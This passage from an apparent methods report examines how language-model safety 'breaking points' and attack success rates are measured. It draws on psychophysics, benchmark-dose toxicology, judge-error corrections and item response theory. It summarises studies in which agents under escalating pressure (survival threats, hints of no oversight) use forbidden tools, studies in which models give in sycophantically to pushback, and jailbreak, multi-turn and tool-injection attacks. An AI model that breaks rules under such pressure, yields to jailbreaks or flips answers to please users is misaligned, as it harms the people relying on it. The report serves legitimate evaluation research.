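Experimenters can make a listener more willing to say "yes", for example by changing the rewards for right and wrong answers. Under the barrier theory, *s* should stay the same when they do this, because the ear has not changed.

Signal detection theory, the alternative that Swets defended, has no barrier. Every trial produces a randomly varying level of internal evidence, and the listener says "yes" when it exceeds a criterion. Suppose the evidence averages 0 in silence and 1 when there is a tone, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A cautious listener with a criterion of 1 reports 50% of the tones and gives false alarms on 16% of silent trials. A bolder listener with a criterion of 0 reports 84% of the tones and gives false alarms on 50% of silent trials. The barrier formula gives *s* = 0.41 for the first listener and *s* = 0.68 for the second, although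 their hearing is identical.

According to the National Academies, extensive tests led researchers to reject the barrier model and to conclude that the formula for correcting guesses does not separate sensitivity from the tendency to say "yes". Swets wrote in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology research report that separating the two let researchers unify data from different experimental procedures.

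The first of two lessons for language models concerns the baseline rate *g* in the psychometric function. Like the rejected correction, it treats baseline failures as a fixed share of runs, unrelated to the pressure. This assumption hardly matters when the baseline is a few per cent, but when a model fails a third of the time without any pressure, the fitted threshold depends heavily on it.

A developer can also raise a model's breaking point just by making it refuse more, since a model that refuses everything never breaks. When OpenAI adjusted the point at which GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests, it moved a criterion. A higher breaking point afterwards would not show that the models had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To test that, testers also need to measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, the counterpart of the silent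 trials.

### From "no observed effect" to the benchmark dose

Toxicologists came to use a curve by a different route. The European Food Safety Authority's *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2009) explains that assessments of most substances in food that had been tested on animals traditionally relied on the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). This is the highest dose in an experiment at which researchers found no significant harm compared with untreated animals. Testers of language models use the same kind of number when they report that a model withstood every attack up to a certain level.

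The weakness of the NOAEL is that it depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for an effect. A small experiment can miss a large effect, so a product appears safer when the company tests it less.

The benchmark dose removes this incentive. Researchers choose the increase in harm they want to detect, often 10%. They fit a curve, estimate the dose that produces this increase, and use the lower end of its confidence interval as the starting point for a safety limit. More data narrow the interval, which normally raises the lower end and rewards careful testing.

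The next table applies both methods to the fitted model from the earlier example. It assumes that failures occur at about the fitted rates and that the tester compares each level with an equal number of runs at zero pressure, none of which fail. The lower bounds are approximate.

| Runs per level | Highest level with no significant effect | Lower bound on the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2.6 |
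| 20 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.9 |

With five runs per level, a tester would probably see two failures at level 6, too few to be statistically significant. The tester could then report "no significant effect" at a level where the model fails almost half the time. A hundred runs would bring the reported level down to 2. With more runs, the benchmark estimate instead rises from a cautious 2.6 towards the true 10% level of 4.2.

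EFSA offered the benchmark dose as an alternative to the NOAEL in 2009. EFSA says it added model averaging in 2017, which combines several curves to allow for uncertainty about which is right. In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) reconfirmed that the method is scientifically more advanced than the NOAEL. They describe the main change in that update as a move from frequentist to Bayesian statistics.

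A developer could adopt this approach fairly easily by reporting the level at which a model's failures reach 10%, with a lower bound, instead of announcing that the model did not break below level 6. Choosing 10% would still be a policy decision, and that rate would be far too high for a request that could lead to mass casualties.

### Sigmoid responses to examples in the prompt

Researchers have applied these methods to AI systems for some years. In *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built a virtual psychology laboratory and used staircases to measure the eyesight of a game-playing program, which was worse than human eyesight at the same image resolution. In *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, Nicholson (2020) drew response curves for programs that recognize pedestrians as the images became more distorted. Both studies used a physical property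 of the image as the dose.

The best evidence that language models follow such a curve comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026). The researchers put up to 128 example exchanges in a model's prompt, all answered as a particular persona would, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next yes-or-no question as that persona would. Three of the five personas had harmful traits, such as psychopathy. In some runs the researchers also used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations to push it towards or away from the persona.

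Their model treats each example as evidence. If *N* is the number of examples and *m* the strength of the steering, the log-odds that the model answers in persona are

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

The symbols *a* and *b* have new meanings here. The constant *b* is the model's starting tendency, which is negative when the persona is unlikely, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *γ* is the weight of the evidence. The exponent 1 − *α* makes each further example count for less than the one before. The crossover point, at which the persona becomes more likely than not, is

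*N*\* = [−(*a m* + *b*) / *γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

With *b* = −4, *γ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and no steering, the probability is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the crossover from 16 examples to 9. The response is a logistic curve in the square root of *N*, so even a dose that testers can count may need rescaling before the curve looks symmetrical.

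For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 on held-out data, averaged over the five personas, and 0.97 for the crossover points. This is good evidence that a breaking point can be a stable, predictable property of a model under fixed conditions.

This support is narrower than the correlations suggest. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fit, but not on new personas or new models. They also read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model, which testers of commercial models can rarely do. This removes sampling noise and the need for a judge. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The formula also described averages over many prompts better than the raw results, and a smooth average can result from quite different behaviour on individual prompts.

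### A ladder of twelve pressure levels

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to what people usually mean by pressure. The researchers gave 12 models the role of an agent, a program that carries out a task by using software tools. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one that would also complete the task. The instructions warned the agent about the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, which the researchers attributed to the system behind the tool, so the agent could finish only by breaking the rules. None of the tools had real effects.

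If the agent held out, it received a message that increased the pressure, and then another, up to level 12. Level 0 had no pressure message. The messages drew on six kinds of pressure, one kind per run:

- time
- money
- scarce resources
- threats to the agent's own survival
- offers of power
- hints that nobody was watching

For each kind, the researchers defined five components with graded intensities, which they raised at each level while making the senders more senior. The agent had up to 12 turns per level, and the conversation kept its full history. A run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or had gone through every level. With 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an agent copying or spreading itself), this made 5,874 tasks.

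Sehwag and colleagues report each model's overall failure rate and the share of its failures that had occurred by each level. Multiplying the two gives the approximate percentage of all runs that had failed by that level.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 58 | 69 | 77 | 78 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 31 | 51 | 71 | 77 | 78 |
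| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 28 | 38 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 36 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, have similar breaking points, with failure rates that pass 50% at level 1 and level 2, respectively. But without pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 37% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 4%. The psychometric function includes this difference as a baseline rate, which a single breaking point leaves out.

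Six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, never reached 50%. A tester can report only that their median breaking points, if they exist, lie above level 12. Claude Sonnet 4's curve had almost stopped rising by level 4, so there is little reason to expect that a few more levels of the same kind would have brought it to 50%. GPT-4o's curve was still rising at the end, but reporting both models as "above level 12" leaves out this difference.

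Sehwag and colleagues also give each model a "resilience" score, the average level at which it failed, counting only runs that ended in failure. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 2.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 1.8, so the model that failed in 78% of runs appears more resilient than the one that failed in 12%. Claude's few failures came early, and the score excludes the 88% of runs in which it withstood all 12 levels. An average breaking point has to account for these censored runs.

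### Does failure rise with dose?

Levitt lists four assumptions behind the usual methods:

1. The response becomes more likely as the dose rises.
2. The curve does not change during the test.
3. The curve has a known mathematical form.
4. Each response is independent of the earlier ones.

A staircase requires only the first. If the curve crosses 50% more than once, the starting point may determine which crossing the staircase finds.

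The PropensityBench results can't be used to test this assumption, because the percentages in the table are cumulative. A run that has failed stays failed, so the curve would rise even if the messages had no effect, because each level gives the agent another opportunity to fail. The percentage of remaining runs that fail at each level is more useful. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was about 28% at level 1, 29% at level 2, 19% at level 4 and 6% at level 6.

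Stronger pressure appeared to work less well, probably because the scenarios in which the model was easier to move had already dropped out. Conversation length and the number of errors from the safe tool also changed with the pressure. To separate these effects, a tester would have to start fresh runs directly at level 6, as the method of constants requires. Sehwag and colleagues chose a design closer to the method of limits, which resembles how pressure builds in a workplace but does not give the failure probability at each dose.

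Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect of steering stopped growing when the steering was very strong, so they limited their analysis to moderate strengths. Verbal pressure may have similar limits. For instance, an absurdly urgent message could make a model suspicious, although neither study tested this.

### Are the trials independent?

Human subjects remember earlier trials and get tired. Levitt describes a listener whose 50% level differed by roughly one decibel depending on whether the previous answer was "yes" or "no". He checks for this by running two staircases at once, using one only after positive responses and the other only after negative ones. If the two settle at different levels, the responses are not independent.

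Language models have an advantage here, because a tester can start every run in a new conversation. Under fixed settings, these runs should be nearly independent, provided the company does not change the model during the test. Turns within one conversation are not, so the level-by-level results of PropensityBench apply to an agent that has already been through all the lower levels. The same message might have a different effect on an agent that has not.

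### Is the scale meaningful?

To use thresholds in this way, Leibo and colleagues require only that the task have meaningful difficulty parameters. Decibels and milligrams meet this requirement, but the levels of an uncalibrated pressure ladder may not. In PropensityBench, the share of failures rose from 3.8% at level 3 to 8.4% at level 4 for GPT-4o, and from 4.6% to 11.4% for o3-mini, which suggests that the steps are uneven.

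On a ladder of this kind, the median level does not depend on how the levels are labelled. In the worked example, failures first exceed 50% at the fourth level, so a tester who labels the levels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would identify the same message as one who labels them A to E.

The slope depends on how the tester numbers the levels. Suppose one model's failure rate rises from 25% to 75% between levels 2 and 4, and another's does so between levels 8 and 12. The first model's curve looks steeper because the rise takes two levels instead of four. If the tester replaces each level with its base-2 logarithm, the first rise takes one unit and the second about 0.6, so the second model's curve is now steeper. Neither numbering is more correct, so the claim that one model "breaks more suddenly" is meaningless without a justified scale.

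Values between the levels also depend on how the levels are numbered. If the tester squares the labels in the worked example and refits the logistic curve, the midpoint is 41. Converted back to the old scale, the midpoint moves from 6.2 to 6.4 and the 5% level moves from 3.5 to 3.0. The change is small near the middle, where there are data on both sides, and larger in the tail, where the result depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

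Sehwag and colleagues built the ladder so that overall pressure increases with each message, but that order may not hold for every model. The breaking point also depends on the kind of pressure. GPT-4o failed in 55% of runs with hints that nobody was watching and in 36% of runs with threats to its own survival. Both ladders end at level 12, but GPT-4o has a median breaking level only on the first, because it failed in fewer than half of the runs on the second.

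Changing the scenario can matter as much as the pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 16% to 59%. Its curve reached 50% at about pressure level 4 with the new name, having never reached it with the original.

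## The case that the number describes the test rather than the model

The new tool name gave o4-mini a 50% breaking point without any change to the model. People who think a breaking point describes the test consider this normal. In their view, a tester who replaces the attacker, the requests or the judge measures a different quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues make this argument through an analogy with medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one. These percentages matter to doctors because they estimate what would happen to other patients. If the researchers had compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on the other, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part. Researchers who compare attack success rates (ASRs) often make this kind of mistake without noticing.

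### What an attack success rate estimates

An ASR is an estimate, and the estimand is the quantity it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three parts. The success criteria, *s*, state exactly which replies count as failures. The distribution of goals gives the requests that attackers would make and how often they would make them. The constraints cover what the attacker can do, such as how many attempts they have and whether they can see the model's weights. For a single attempt, the estimand is the probability

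α = P(*s*(*R*) = 1),

where *R* is the model's reply to a request drawn from that distribution.

Testers cannot observe any of these parts directly, so they use a judge in place of the success criteria, a list of prompts in place of the distribution, and a particular attack method in place of the attacker. Two ASRs therefore support a claim about which model is safer only if the two estimands are worth comparing for that claim (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a good estimate of its own estimand (measurement validity).

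Giving two models the same test does not guarantee a valid comparison. For example, if a developer has trained its new model on the test's prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing for that model as for the old one. A valid comparison also does not always require identical tests. Testers comparing toxic speech in English and French need different prompts for each language, but they can apply one definition of toxic speech to both.

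The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks raised the average rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The previous release had reported an increase of 19.8 points for text systems. The paper cautions that the smaller increase is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and evaluators changed between releases.

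A poor list of requests can be enough to make an ASR invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests from a 2024 evaluation by Chu and colleagues, who reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Complying with only one of the ten would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless, so answering those two would raise a model's ASR without showing that the model had broken.

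### One attempt or the best of many

A one-shot ASR, which is based on single replies, estimates a different quantity from a best-of-*K* rate (also called ASR@N). If the model fails on a request with probability *p* per attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails at least once in *K* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

One-shot tests and tests with repeated attempts can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, and another always fails on 20% of requests and never on the rest. The first model looks safer in a one-shot test, with an ASR of 10% against 20%. With 50 independent attempts per request, its ASR rises to 99.5%, while the other model's stays at 20%. Both results are correct because the two tests measure different quantities.

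Published comparisons have mixed success rates from a single attempt with success rates from many. In a 2023 study of Llama 2, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from choosing the best of 392 replies to each request, while the 31% came from one reply each. Over 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of succeeding each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods evaluated by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

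It is also easy to confuse the success rate of the best single attack with that of an attacker who can try several. If three attacks each work on a different third of the requests, the best single attack has a success rate of 33%, but an attacker who may try all three succeeds on every request. A defender needs the 33% figure if the worry is one widely shared jailbreak, and the 100% figure if it is a persistent individual.

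### Judges that err differently on different models

Even with coherent estimands, judge error can create a difference between two equally safe models. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly counts as failures. The expected ASR for single attempts is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail on half of all requests:

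| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B appears much less safe than System A, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Equal accuracy on both systems doesn't prevent this, because the judge tends to miss failures by System A and to flag failures by System B that didn't occur. If the true attack success rate is 0.50, a judge that is 80% accurate could produce an expected measured rate anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, depending on which kind of mistake it makes.

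If testers know the two error rates, they can reverse the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with error rates estimated from replies that people have also labelled. In the example, it recovers the true rate of 0.50 for both systems. But if the tester labels only System A's replies and assumes that the judge has the same error rates on System B, the corrected rate for System B is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this as a reason that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one.

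Changing the judge has reversed rankings of models by attack success rate. In a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, one attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Judges can disagree without either making an error, because they may apply different success criteria. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested every combination of prompt set and scoring method from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models. They generated each reply once and passed it to all five scorers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of replies unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details.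 A tester could defend a strict or a loose standard, but the two scorers estimate different quantities.

### An experiment that varies one part of the test at a time

The studies so far show that tests can disagree, but they usually change several things at once. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effects of these changes on sycophancy, which here means giving way when a user pushes back on an answer. They ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them current or recent.

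Each replay begins with a question, such as whether the narrator of a short story did something wrong, followed by an answer the model gave earlier. The user then adds one line of pushback and asks for the answer again. The matched control omits that line but is otherwise identical. The effect of the line is the share of answers that change when it is present, minus the share that change when it is absent.

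The subtraction matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. A raw flip rate would count those changes as sycophancy.

In one family of lines, the user states the opposite opinion with varying confidence. In the other, the user disputes the answer without offering an alternative. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a fairly confident opinion and of a mild dispute across 240 moral stories.

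| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini gave way to the opinion almost three times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku gave way to the dispute more than four times as often as GPT-5 mini. Which of them is more sycophantic therefore depends on the kind of pushback.

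The models' rankings show the same pattern. The three strengths of opinion ranked the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and so did the three polite disputes, at 0.88. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Between an opinion and a dispute, the average was −0.01, so the researchers could infer almost nothing about how the models would rank on a test based on disputes from how they ranked on one based on opinions.

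The result held when Huang and Zhang repeated the test with 80 new stories and reworded lines, so it does not depend on a few odd sentences. Agreement within families still exceeded agreement between them by 0.65, compared with 0.86 in the original test. The main weakness is that the correlations cover only ten models, excluding GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study late. The confidence intervals account for the choice of stories but not the choice of models. Another ten models could show a moderate correlation between the families, though the result would have to be very different to justify a single score.

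### The same items are not equally hard for every model

Huang and Zhang also measured how settled each model was on each story before any pushback. They asked for a verdict 21 times. If *p* is the share of one of the two verdicts, the closeness to the model's decision boundary is

*u* = 1 − |2*p* − 1|.

This measure is 0 when all 21 verdicts agree and approaches 1 when they split evenly. The effect of an opposite opinion was about 40 points larger near the boundary than on stories with unanimous verdicts, and the effect of a mild dispute was about 37 points larger.

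The overall score therefore depends on the mix of items. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points on stories where its verdicts all agreed and by 91.7 points on the ten stories near its boundary. Its overall effect was 25.5 points because most of the 240 stories were easy for it to decide. With more borderline stories, the same model would have looked far more sycophantic.

Using the same stories for every model does not fully solve this problem, because each model has its own boundary. One model may give mixed verdicts on a story that another judges consistently, so the share of borderline items in the same test can differ between models.

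The answer format also changes the results. When Huang and Zhang asked for "yes" or "no" instead of a free reply, the correlation between the two families rose from about zero to 0.65. Part of this increase is probably an artefact, because pressure also made models more likely to write "no" whatever the question. When they used only the phrasing that this tendency could not inflate, the correlation was 0.34.

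### What this can show about requests for harmful help

Neither set of questions in the sycophancy study contains a request that a model should refuse. The researchers did not treat any verdict on the moral stories as correct, so a changed answer is not necessarily a failure. A model that reconsiders a hard case may be doing what its developer wants.

The arithmetic questions do have correct answers, so the researchers could distinguish correcting an error from giving in. When presented with an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points, usually after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A single flip rate would count both behaviors as giving in.

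Refusals of harmful requests differ from both kinds of question because developers train them directly and a written policy often specifies the right reply. The zero correlation between model rankings under different kinds of pressure may therefore not hold for misuse. The experiment does refute the general assumption that any reasonable form of pressure will reveal the same underlying order. The boundary effect suggests that refusals of borderline requests would be easier to shift than refusals of flagrant ones, but that needs to be tested on actual refusals.

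Evidence from attacks is more direct and shows milder disagreement. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested models with an identical malicious instruction hidden either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Ranking the models by whichever attack worked better against each one, instead of by the tool-output attack alone, changed the order of 15 of the 78 pairs. About four in five comparisons therefore held, which is much better than the sycophancy result but not good enough for a close decision. The safety training that made Qwen3-4B harder to break with one attack and easier with another produced the same kind of reversal.

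### One message or a conversation

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products and has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to earlier replies.

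| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24 | 43 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34 | 88 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning have the same single-turn attack success rate (ASR), but under multi-turn attack one was the hardest of the 15 models to break and the other was the easiest. Models with low single-turn rates also differed under multi-turn attack, where GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5.

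The study does not show that conversation itself caused these differences. The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different sets of attacks, and Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with a high success rate. Conley and Chang also reused existing success labels without rechecking them, and judges may not be equally accurate on long conversations and short replies. The 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, and attacks within one conversation are probably not independent, so the reported intervals are likely too narrow and small differences call for particular caution.

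These problems cannot plausibly explain an 80-point gap between two models on the same multi-turn test. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which does not come from a security vendor, also found that adding jailbreak attacks substantially changed the models' ranking. Llama models' failure rates rose sharply, while Claude models' sometimes fell.

### The reply from item response theory

A defender of a general breaking point can accept that raw scores depend on the test and still hope to infer a property of the model from them. Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams. A score of 60% on a hard exam may show more ability than 80% on an easy one, so examiners estimate how difficult the questions are and adjust the scores.

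*aiXamine* (2026) reports an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories in its jailbreak tests, and takes this as evidence that safety fails to generalize. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers seldom calibrate difficulty across categories. A model may do worse on hate speech than on adult content because the hate speech requests are harder to handle, not because its training is weaker there.

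Item response theory separates the two. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used its two-parameter model, in which the probability that model *m* responds safely to item *j* is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ))).

The model's ability, *θ*, is a latent trait, which researchers infer from answers because they cannot observe it directly. The difficulty, *b*, is higher for items that more models handle badly. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply an item separates safer from less safe models.

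When *θ* equals *b*, the probability of a safe reply is 50%. The ability *θ* is therefore a breaking point, measured in request difficulty instead of amount of pressure. The formula is the same logistic curve that psychologists use to measure thresholds, with *θ* as the midpoint and *a* as the slope.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1. Model A, with an ability of 1, takes an easy test whose items have a difficulty of −1, and responds safely 88% of the time. Model B, with an ability of 2, takes a hard test whose items have a difficulty of 2, and responds safely 50% of the time. Model A has the higher raw score, but after adjusting for difficulty, the estimated abilities are 1 for Model A and 2 for Model B, so Model B is safer. Model A would have responded safely only 27% of the time on Model B's test.

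This works only if the item difficulties are on a common scale and a single trait explains the answers. A common scale usually requires that some models have answered items from both tests. If a single trait does explain the answers, and every item has a positive discrimination, the model with the higher ability has the better chance of a safe reply on every item. Harder items lower both models' scores, but only chance can reverse their order.

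That consequence makes the theory testable. The order of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reverses between opinions and disputes, and the order of Nova 2 Lite and Gemini 3 Pro reverses between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Both reversals are too large to be due to chance, and a single trait can't explain them under any adjustment for difficulty.

### How many traits does a safety benchmark measure?

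Within one benchmark, the single-trait model does better. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted it to six safety benchmarks, and the estimated abilities ranked the language models almost exactly as the full scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. When they chose the most informative items for each model, they needed only six of one benchmark's 5,694 items to reproduce its ranking with a correlation of 0.91. On HarmBench, 17 items chosen this way gave a correlation of 0.90, but 17 random items did just as well.

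These results show that testers can save a lot of money, but they don't show that the benchmarks measure one thing. A shortened exam covering both French and chemistry could also reproduce the full exam's ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait. They also warn that difficulty and discrimination depend on the models in the sample and are not intrinsic to the items, so a new kind of model could require a new calibration.

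*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested the single-trait assumption directly, using 81 language models' answers to 398 HarmBench items. Of these items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. The researchers fitted each statistical model to 80% of the answers and measured how well it predicted the rest, mainly by log-loss, which is lower when the statistical model gives more probability to the answers that occurred.

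| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, no preset groups | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, grouped by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, grouped by category of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The three-parameter model, the fairest single-trait comparison, gives a language model a minimum chance of passing each item, however low its ability. The three-trait model still predicted better in all five random divisions of the data, raising the typical probability given to the correct outcome from about 72% to 77%. Seven traits predicted slightly better than three but needed more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues prefer three.

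Copyright is the most distinct of the three traits. Its correlations with the other two are only 0.451 and 0.603, while the traits for direct requests and longer scenarios have a correlation of 0.785 with each other. A plausible reason is that whether a model reproduces protected text depends largely on what it memorized in training, and much less on whether it recognizes a request as harmful.

When the researchers removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five divisions, but adding the second trait lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Most of the practical problem with HarmBench therefore seems to come from the copyright items. A score without them would still mix two traits, but the traits are related closely enough for the score to be a reasonable summary of how often models refuse.

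The audit also checked whether models from different developers with the same estimated ability did equally well on each item. OpenAI and Anthropic models differed on 13 items when ability was estimated as a single overall score, but on only one when it was estimated separately for each of the three types of request. The apparent differences between developers may have come from averaging unlike items, though Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate estimates could also have hidden real differences. The comparison covered only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and two language models judged all the answers.

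The right number of traits is unsettled. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used eight benchmarks, with 134 models in this part of the analysis, and still could not determine whether the number was two or three.

A few traits may not be enough to predict which individual attacks will work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small models, each from a different existing pretraining run (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text). They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, and sent the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt. Failure rates on individual prompts had an average correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from runs that used the same data with different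 random seeds. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

This finding counts against a single number, but also against the idea that results describe only the test. Each model's pattern of failures was so stable that Chang and colleagues could use it to identify the pretraining run among all 75 without a mistake, so the pattern is a real property of the model. An average over prompts discards most of that pattern, and what remains depends on which prompts the tester chose.

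### Comparisons that survive

The safest comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest of the test fixed. In Cisco's multi-turn test, switching on reasoning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%. The attacks and success criteria were the same, so both rates are defined the same way. Judge error alone could explain the drop only if the judge's error rates differed by an average of about 45 points between the two settings. A 5-point drop in ASR would be much less convincing unless someone had checked the judge in both settings.

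Large differences between models also persist through many changes to the test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under each combination of prompts and scorers, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. Two models modified to remove refusals were always among the four least safe. In the middle of the ranking, a model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places depending on the combination.

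The wording of the judge's instructions has a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared six models on HarmBench using 12 versions of the instructions. On average, about 94% of pairs of models kept the same order between versions, and the reversals occurred mainly among the four models in the middle of the ranking.

The benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined ranked models more consistently for some categories of harm than for others. The average correlation between rankings was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. A claim that one model resists fraud better than another is therefore likely to hold on a different benchmark, while a similar claim about privacy may not.

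When rankings conflict, a buyer can still compare models on the results that matter for their use. Claude Opus 4.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on both of Cisco's tests, so a buyer choosing between those two doesn't have to decide how to weight the tests. The choice between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite depends on that weighting. Gemini's lower single-turn rate is the relevant figure for a service that accepts only one message per user, while Nova's lower multi-turn rate matters more for a chatbot that holds long conversations.

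## Chance: repeated attempts at the same request

Even with a fixed model, attacker, judge and set of requests, a tester can get a different breaking point on a second run, because the model draws its words at random. The model might first fail on the third attempt at a request today and on the ninetieth tomorrow, so neither number alone can define the breaking point. A quantile, the number of attempts by which the model has failed with some stated probability, stays the same between runs. For a single request, every quantile can be calculated from the probability of failure per attempt. For a set of requests, the quantiles depend on how those probabilities are distributed across the set, and researchers disagree about the shape of that distribution.

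### Verdicts that change between runs

The table shows how often chance changed the verdict when Larsen ran 876 harmful requests with five seeds at each temperature. It gives the percentage of requests that "flipped", meaning that the five seeds did not all lead to the same verdict.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
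| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

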